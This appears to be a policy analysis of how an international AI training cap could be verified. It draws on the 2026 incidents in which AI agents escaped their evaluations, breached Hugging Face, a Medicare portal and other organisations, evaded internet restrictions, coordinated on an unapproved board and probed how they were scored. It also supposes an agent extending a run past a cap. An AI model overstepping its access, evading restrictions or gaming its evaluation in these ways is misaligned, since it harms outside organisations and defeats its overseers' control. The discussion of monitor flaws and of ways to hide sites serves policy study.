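A treaty would be harder to rewrite than a company policy, since one party cannot change it alone. But many of the changes Zhu recorded were to definitions. Google DeepMind, for example, replaced a threshold of roughly doubling the pace of AI research with the vaguer "substantially accelerating", while announcing that it had sharpened its definitions. If a treaty let each company define "training run", a company could loosen the limit in the same way without anyone amending the treaty.

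Laws are closer to treaties than voluntary commitments are, because companies cannot opt out of them. California's law on frontier developers requires them to publish and justify material changes to their safety frameworks. In Zhu's sample, companies failed to precisely identify 60 per cent of changes before the law took effect and 67 per cent afterwards. The comparison covers only eight revisions, so it doesn't show that the law failed, but it gives no sign of improvement either. A company can give the reason the law requires for a change without listing every commitment it has altered.

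California can fine a company up to $1 million each time the company violates its own framework, as Stelling and colleagues note. The company in the earlier example trained on 30,000 chips for 24 days past the cap, which would cost about $35 million at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. A fine equal to 3 per cent of that sum would hardly deter a company willing to spend it on a better model. Compliance with paperwork rules that cost little to follow is therefore weak evidence that companies would obey a cap that made them give up their next model.

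### AI agents that got out of their tests

Several incidents in 2026 tested whether companies controlled their own systems. In July, OpenAI was evaluating the hacking skills of AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. Between 11 and 13 July, hundreds of them broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI had operational control throughout, because its staff ran the evaluation, but according to its technical report it did not discover that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

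METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack with another research group, Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a board that nobody had approved, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the evaluation was scored. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of this investigation. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, could not question the model involved and had no direct access to the relevant infrastructure data. They also had to leave much of the analysis to other AI agents, which were often unreliable.

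News of an earlier incident took much longer to reach the people affected. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI learned of this in August, six to eleven weeks later, and told the Australian government on 10 September, 12 weeks after the incident. The company had control over the delay after it learned of the incident, which lasted at least ten days. Slow detection or slow reporting would also hold up a warning through the US–China incident channel.

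Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had breached three outside organisations during evaluations dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency. The company attributed these breaches to misconfigured tests. In September it disclosed a fourth case. An evaluation of hacking skills gives an agent imitation targets inside a closed network. If the network is misconfigured, the agent may be able to reach real organisations while following its instructions to attack.

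Mascellino mentions a testing incident at Meta alongside those at OpenAI and Anthropic, and a Google model also breached an outside system during a test. The rival companies have separate staff and test sites, so these failures probably stem from a shared problem, such as the difficulty of containing capable agents, as well as from individual mistakes.

Developers use outside firms for some security testing, which can divide control further. Anthropic paused its external cyber evaluations after the breaches. In such a test, the contractor may control the network while the developer controls the model, and each can assume that the other has checked the connection. An agent could then get out without either company's leaders approving anything improper.

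| Incident | Operational control | When the company knew | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal, 18 June | OpenAI | August | Australian government told on 10 September |
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | OpenAI's evaluation staff | 20 July | Hugging Face on 16 July; detailed reports on 26 August |
| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic and whoever ran the test sites | By 30 July | 30 July |
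| Breach of internet restrictions, 20 September | OpenAI's training staff | By 25 September | By 25 September |

Most of the dates come from the companies, and they do not show which executives knew or when. Any incidents that nobody noticed are missing, as they are from the record of past breaches of other agreements.

### Breaches that nobody decided on

When a local unit commits an unauthorised breach, somebody in the unit has normally decided to do it. In the Hugging Face case, the local unit was the OpenAI team that ran the evaluation, and as far as is known, nobody on that team chose the target. The team had told its agents to carry out attacks within a test, but the agents went beyond those instructions, which surprised both the team and OpenAI's leaders.

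Even if the AI agent is treated as the local unit, penalties would not deter it, because nobody can fine it or end its career. Penalties can only influence the people who build the test site and decide what the agent may access. Those people may be careless, but they gain nothing from the breach, so money for better containment could do more than a larger fine.

Agents also act less independently of one another than people do. If one employee in a hundred would break a rule, a team of 1,200 might contain 12 such people. Copies of one model are likely to respond similarly to the same situation, and at Hugging Face more than half of the agents took part. Their messages to each other probably increased the number that did.

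A treaty could address this by holding the operator responsible for whatever its agents do, much as a state is responsible for soldiers who disobey orders. Governments would then not have to argue about what an agent intended.

The incidents involved break-ins. No known case involves an agent exceeding a limit on training, but that could change as companies hand more of their research to AI. An agent authorized to schedule training jobs might extend a promising run past a cap because it was told to improve the model. The logs would record the extra computation, but no person would have ordered it.

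### When leaders stopped their own teams

Company leaders also halted work several times in 2026. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It kept its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August. On 31 August Anthropic said it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as well as halting the external evaluations.

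On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around its internet restrictions and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and said by 25 September that it would pause all other training, evaluation and use of its most capable models in which the models had access to tools. The Press Trust of India linked the pause to this incident, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in additional safeguards.

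Reuters then reported on 28 September, citing The Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra planned for October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

Together these decisions are fairly good evidence that leaders can stop expensive work quickly once they know about a problem. A laboratory that can pause its largest run for safety reasons could also stop one that reaches a cap. This makes it harder for a government to claim that halting a company's run would be technically impossible.

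These pauses are weaker evidence about whether leaders would want to stop. The companies paused after embarrassing failures, when continuing might have brought lawsuits, new regulation or another attack, whereas a cap would require them to stop a training run that was going well. They also chose how long each pause lasted and when the safeguards were good enough, and most of what is known comes from their own announcements. Shelving a release also leaves the company with the trained model. GPT-6.1 Astra would count against a limit on training whether or not customers ever used it.

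### Chip smuggling and the companies in between

Export controls on AI chips depend on compliance by a longer chain of companies. A chip may pass from Nvidia to a server manufacturer, a distributor and a data-centre operator before anyone uses it, and each seller relies on what the buyer says about its destination. The controls are weak evidence about a jointly agreed cap, but they do show how well a government's rule holds when several private firms have to follow it.

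At least one case has ended in a conviction. In December 2025, the US Justice Department announced that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner, Alan Hao Hsu, had pleaded guilty to smuggling offences. They had used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that is a little over 5,000 chips, about a sixth of the number in the example training run.

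Other cases rest on allegations. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had misled suppliers about who would use servers that may have contained restricted Nvidia chips. A minister valued the servers at about $390 million. The suspicions about Megaspeed, the Singapore data-centre operator, also remain unproven. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server manufacturer Super Micro and two other people with diverting servers to China. The company was not a defendant and said it was cooperating.

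Court cases capture only part of the smuggling trade. The Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That wide range shows how little anyone knows about where the chips went. In May 2025, well before he testified to Congress about smuggling, Nvidia's chief executive said there was no evidence of diversion.

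In the Hao Global case and the allegations from Singapore, customers appear to have deceived the manufacturers, much as Toshiba Machine deceived Japan's trade ministry. The Super Micro charges are more worrying for an agreement on training, because they concern insiders at a company that is supposed to apply the rules. Prosecutors allege that the defendants set up thousands of dummy servers so that auditors would believe the real ones were still in place. An inspector who counts machines to enforce a training cap would need to tell dummy servers from real ones.

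## Whether verification can detect a breach by a local unit

An inspector looking for dummy servers knows which building to enter, but to check a cap on training, a government would also need to know what the real servers had been computing and whether there were others in buildings it didn't know about. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides this work into three tasks: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing new chips under monitoring and finding hidden capacity. It starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break an agreement must be under some form of control.

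### Three tasks for inspectors

The company team in the earlier example trained for 24 days past the cap at a known site, so catching it would depend on monitoring the chips there. Koopmanschap and Barten describe arrangements that they consider technically sufficient to keep monitored chips within the rules. Every chip sits in a monitored facility, where cameras and instruments record what happens. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work to see whether they get the declared results. If they still have doubts, the operator switches the chips off and the inspectors check that they stay off.

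Inspectors would bring new chips under monitoring by following each one from the factory to an approved data centre. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced chips, three companies supply the fast memory they need, and only ASML of the Netherlands makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Koopmanschap and Barten think that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today, and that governments could halt production as a last resort. Chips could still disappear on the way to the data centre, as the smuggling cases suggest.

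Hidden capacity means existing chips at undeclared sites. If inspectors tracked every new chip, they would have to search for hidden sites mainly when the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect this search to fail first as breaches require less computation, because small sites are hard to tell from ordinary buildings.

A research team can let a training run continue without approval from above, but a research team or military command could rarely acquire 10,000 chips and a building without such approval. Hidden sites are therefore mostly a problem when superiors order the breach, while unauthorised breaches are more likely at sites that inspectors already monitor.

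### What outsiders can see

Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to the company that owns them. Epoch attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of these, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is more than 30 times the number in the example run, although the chips are unlikely to be in one place.

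A verifier can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. Epoch's catalogue of individual data centres covers about 15 per cent of the world's AI chips, partly because it includes only large sites.

Satellite images can help to find data centres. The researcher Joshua Clymer wrote a program that searches for them. In his sample it found every site with more than 10 megawatts, enough power for about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and missed all four smaller ones. A 10-megawatt data centre needs large cooling equipment but fits into about 2,000 square metres. Only 3 per cent of US commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Smaller data centres use cooling equipment like that of hospitals and hotels.

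Four missed sites are weak evidence about small data centres in general. A program that detected half of such centres would still miss all four about once in 16 tries. Electricity records could add some information, but smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw large amounts of power day and night.

These results apply to sites that nobody has tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, though they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide. They warn that their 10,000 figure relies on one analysis of public information and that their estimates for concealed sites are very uncertain. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites than public researchers can. The analysis also leaves out consumer graphics chips, which might contribute to a breach as training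 methods improve.

### How the level of the cap affects detection

The size of a hidden site determines how long a forbidden run would take. At 40 per cent of their top speed, 10,000 H100s perform about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. The table shows how long sites of different sizes, also running at 40 per cent, would need to reach four possible caps.

| H100s | 10²⁴ operations | 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁷ |
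|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days |

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, four of which set a strict limit on training. The lowest limit is 10²⁴ operations, in a draft agreement by Aaron Scher of MIRI and his colleagues. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues propose 10²⁵. Anthony Aguirre proposes 10²⁷, as do Andrea Miotti and colleagues.

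With a cap of 10²⁷, a site just small enough to escape the satellite program would have to run for about eight years to break the agreement. With a cap of 10²⁴, the same site would need three days, and a site a tenth the size would need a month. A low cap therefore works only if inspectors can account for nearly every chip, which is why Scher and colleagues' draft would monitor groups of chips with as little capacity as 16 H100s. A high cap is much easier to check, but it may be shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because it would leave many developers' plans unchanged.

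The table also suggests how often inspectors would need to check a known site. If they read the logs once a month, they might discover the 24-day overrun only after the team had finished the model. If they read them weekly, they would find it in time to stop most of the extra training.

Miotti and colleagues also propose a strict limit on computing speed of 10¹⁹ operations a second, and Aguirre proposes one of 10²⁰. The lower limit is about the combined top speed of 10,000 H100 chips. An inspector could check a limit like this largely by counting connected chips, without knowing what they had computed or where one run ended and the next began. But such a limit could also restrict harmless work that needs the same equipment.

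### Six ways of checking and whose cooperation they need

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, describes six "layers" of verification. Each layer is a separate way to check that declared work is what the operator claims and that there is no undeclared work. The layers cover activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

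Baker and colleagues treat the inspected party as a single "Prover", whether it is a company or a government. The table's last two columns separate the local unit from the centre, based on what each layer would require in practice.

| Layer | Method | Unit's cooperation | Centre's cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign records of the work they do | Needed to keep the features working | Needed to require suitable chips |
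| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | Needed for installation and access | Needed to admit the devices |
| Physical sensors | Inspectors compare power use and other readings with declared work | Needed for installation and access | Needed to admit the sensors |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report breaches in confidence | Managers' help not needed, but one employee must be willing | Needed for legal protection and safe contact |
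| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Staff must attend and answer | Needed to give inspectors access |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and other sources | Not needed | Not needed |

Security features in the chips could give the most exact account of a training run. One, secure boot, lets a chip start only with approved system software, which could then keep records that the operator cannot alter. But in 2024 alone, Intel counted 55 weaknesses in such security technologies across its own products and those of its rival AMD. Manufacturers usually cannot fix a hardware flaw after production, and replacing 4 million H100 chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

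Network taps and sensors avoid some of these problems, because engineers can attach them to existing chips and both countries can examine the designs. The most thorough taps would still require new hardware next to the chips. Sensors give only approximate results. If they left 5 per cent of the work of 30,000 H100s unexplained, that would equal the output of 1,500 chips. At 40 per cent of top speed, those chips would need more than five years to reach 10²⁶ operations, but only 19 days to reach 10²⁴.

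A government that wants to keep its promise can order a company to accept all these devices. If the company refuses, the government has reason to suspect a breach before finding one, and the agreement could treat the refusal as a violation. If the government ordered the breach, it can help the unit mislead the inspectors. The technical layers are therefore likely to work better against an unauthorised breach than an ordered one.

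Baker and colleagues point out that a violator will look for the weakest part of a verification system. Suppose inspectors have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a breach at a declared site but a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one. A government planning a breach would choose the hidden site and face a 20 per cent risk of detection. A research team that controls only its own declared cluster would face the 90 per cent risk. Judging a system by its weakest part may therefore understate how well it would restrain local units.

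The verification layers that rely on people could be ready sooner than the technical ones. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 lists 287 contributors, Meta's on Llama 3 lists 529 and Google's on Gemini lists 1,254, and any of these people might have noticed if the training run had been forbidden. But a government could use a much smaller, carefully vetted team, and fewer people may be involved as AI takes over more of the work. Baker and colleagues expect that a determined violator could get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them.

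### Research, deployment and military sites

Counting chips does little to help verify a ban on AI research. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites a study that found about half of the technical advances behind Llama 3 and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than eight H100-equivalents to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. However, some advances that work well in small experiments fail in large ones, so a secret team might eventually need a bigger site to test its ideas.

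Scher lists 28 possible measures, many of which monitor people and organisations. Known laboratories could let an AI system search their code for forbidden methods and report only those findings to inspectors. They could also register research plans before starting work, which would make it harder for a team that departed from its plan to call the breach an accident. Inspectors could also look for new methods in large training runs, which would make it riskier for a secret project to use a declared cluster for its final model.

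In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or control the use of finished models. Fifteen have a technical basis in products already on sale, but Ansari judged none adequate against a highly capable state that was running the model itself. The ratings are mainly one researcher's judgement, though a second person independently rated seven of the methods and gave five of them the same rating.

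Deployment can also undermine a cap on training. A model often does better if it uses more computation on each answer, for instance by making many attempts and choosing the best. In an illustration by Ansari, this reduces the training needed for a capability from 10²⁶ to 10²⁴ operations. A site with 10,000 H100s would then need three days of training instead of 289. Existing computing thresholds do not count the computation a model uses after training.

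Chip counts are even less useful for checking a promise to keep humans involved in military decisions, because the relevant records are held by the command that uses the system. Baker and colleagues include limits on specialised military models among the rules their methods might verify, but warn that a small model may be enough for a narrow military task.

Governments could limit large military runs more easily if they counted military chips along with all the others. Defence ministries would probably ask to exempt some sites from inspection, and the agreement could allow this but limit the number of chips at those sites. About 7,900 H100s running all year at 40 per cent of top speed would reach a cap of 10²⁶ operations, so a command with fewer exempt chips could not break the cap within a year on its own. It could still continue the run into a second year or move the model to another site,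 so the exemption would also need rules on long runs and transfers.

### Assessors, whistleblowers and challenge inspections

Independent experts could also work inside a company for long periods. Charnock and colleagues call this an embedded assessment and recommend giving the experts access similar to that of employees doing comparable work. In the first pilot at a frontier developer, in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing how it monitored its own AI agents. The employee found that changing one software setting could cause the company to misclassify an agent's activity and probably fail to monitor it. METR said the flaw would have been very hard to spot without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems.

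By September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had committed to hosting such assessors. Charnock and colleagues mainly want the assessors to examine how companies control their own use of AI, but suggest they could later check commitments on the pace of development. An assessor who can read the logs and talk to engineers would have a good chance of noticing that a training run had exceeded a cap.

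But assessors also see much more than they need. They may overhear plans for the next model or learn how engineers solve a difficult problem. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving assessors company computers, supervising their work and making them wait before they join a competitor. The company could remove sensitive details from a public report, but the assessor would decide whether the omissions affected the conclusions. These precautions would probably satisfy a company more easily than an army. A foreign government would also need a reason to trust an assessor the company had chosen.

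Governments could make it safer and more rewarding for employees to report a breach. Scher would model the rewards on a programme run by the US Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator, which gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. The programme has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. For secret government projects, Scher suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

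Baker and colleagues propose regular meetings between employees and inspectors, so that a state could not easily silence the employees. They would see some of their employer's claims and could report any that were false. Restricting reports to those claims would protect other secrets, though no programme can ensure that a person who reveals a forbidden run reveals nothing else. The risk may be worth taking, since people with inside knowledge helped to expose most breaches of earlier agreements.

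A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to a site where another country suspects a breach. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand one anywhere in another member state, which has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no country has ever used this power. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how it learned of the site, and it loses credibility if inspectors find nothing. The power might still deter some breaches, but its effect is hard to measure.

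### The number of inspections in 1963

The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar choice when they negotiated a ban on nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the Americans wanted to inspect suspicious sites on Soviet territory. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that the United States suggested 20 inspections in 1960 and the Soviet Union offered three. In November 1961 the Soviet Union withdrew its offer, saying the West wanted to send "NATO spies". By February 1963 the Americans had lowered their request to seven, and the Soviet government said it might accept two or three.

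No calculation could settle whether the number of inspections should be three or seven. Daley argues that each number was a political judgement about how much doubt a government could accept. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*, an official history, notes that even members of President Kennedy's administration disagreed about how many inspections they needed.

The negotiators may also have misunderstood each other. In the State Department's *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25*, an American negotiator recalled a short conversation in October 1962 in which the Soviet deputy foreign minister asked him about two or three inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, came to believe that the United States would accept about that number, which the American government denied.

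On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev told the American and British negotiators that he would allow no inspections, according to a State Department record. They replied that they still preferred a complete ban but would agree to a partial one that needed no inspection. The treaty that followed on 5 August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, but not underground (National Security Archive, 2003).

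The number of visits was only part of the problem. Suppose intelligence agencies find 40 suspicious sites in a year and one of them is a real breach. Inspectors who choose at random have a 7.5 per cent chance of visiting the right site with three inspections and a 17.5 per cent chance with seven. If better intelligence narrows the list to ten sites, the chances rise to 30 and 70 per cent, so three inspections from the shorter list are more likely to find the breach than seven from the longer one.

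Negotiators on AI could make a similar compromise by limiting the largest training runs, which are hardest to hide, and exempting small experiments and military sites. As in 1963, the activities that most needed inspection would continue. The parallel is weaker for local units. A nuclear test was an act of government, so an inspector who found evidence of one would not have had to ask whether a company had acted alone.

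### Checking another government's enforcement

Domestic regulators would probably do much of the daily monitoring, so each government would depend on the quality of the other's regulators. Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each country carries out the three tasks successfully, and say they do not address how the United States and China would check each other's work.

In Daley's imagined agreement, companies and data centres would have to produce records that are hard to alter unnoticed. A technical office run by both countries would compare these records with lists of chips and ask for access if the records and lists did not match. The office would see only certain records, which would limit the exposure of secrets. It would miss any site left off the lists.

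Baker and colleagues suggest using reports of breaches to decide who is to blame. A host government or cloud provider should usually notice a breach on its own territory or machines before a foreign inspector does. Reporting it promptly would count in the host's or provider's favour, but silence could also mean that a weak regulator had missed the breach.

Foreign inspectors could help to tell a weak regulator from a dishonest one by checking a random sample of the sites it had cleared. If the regulator had overlooked breaches at 10 per cent of a large number of sites, a thorough check of five would have a 41 per cent chance of finding at least one breach, and a check of 20 would have an 88 per cent chance. The inspectors could then examine why the regulator had cleared the site. If it lacked engineers, it would need training and money. An order to leave a favoured laboratory alone would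 suggest a tolerated breach.

Sampling would expose fewer secrets than inspecting every site, but it works only if neither the regulator nor the company can influence which sites are chosen. A government might also clean up the sites it expected foreigners to visit. If the armed forces supervised themselves, good results from civilian sites would not show whether they were complying.

### How ready the methods are

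The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* sets out the optimists' case for verification. Frontier training needs large numbers of physical chips, which are easier to count and control than data or software. One company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, so a few firms and governments could set up much of the verification system. The board also suggests that rival countries build and guard data centres together, where they could test sensitive models without handing them over.

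Experts disagree about using security features in chips to verify agreements between states. The board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". It also warns that current technology for testing a model without revealing it is unlikely to withstand every attack by a state.

Falling computing needs are the main reason to doubt that verification would keep working. Suppose better methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take 10²⁴ in a little over four years, and a site with 1,000 H100s could train it in a month. Concentrated chip production would not help inspectors much if enough chips were already in small, unknown sites. Governments could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to inspect more sites and more of what happens in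 them.

Verification therefore looks most promising over the next few years, under a high cap and at declared sites that inspectors may enter. There it has a reasonable chance of catching a company team that lets a run go on too long. It looks much weaker against a government that helps hide a site, or against a military command that nobody outside the armed forces may inspect. Large stocks of untracked chips or a low cap would make those breaches even harder to detect.

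Practical tests have covered only small parts of the problem. Apart from METR's work inside companies, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software. The pilot used chip features that let each party keep its data secret. The companies in all these pilots took part voluntarily, and none of the pilots checked a limit on training. In a more demanding test, two governments would monitor the same declared training run while an independent team tried to exceed the agreed limit unnoticed. Baker and colleagues recommend running pilots and then trying to defeat the equipment, but when they wrote in 2025, hardly anyone was working on most of the technical problems they identified.
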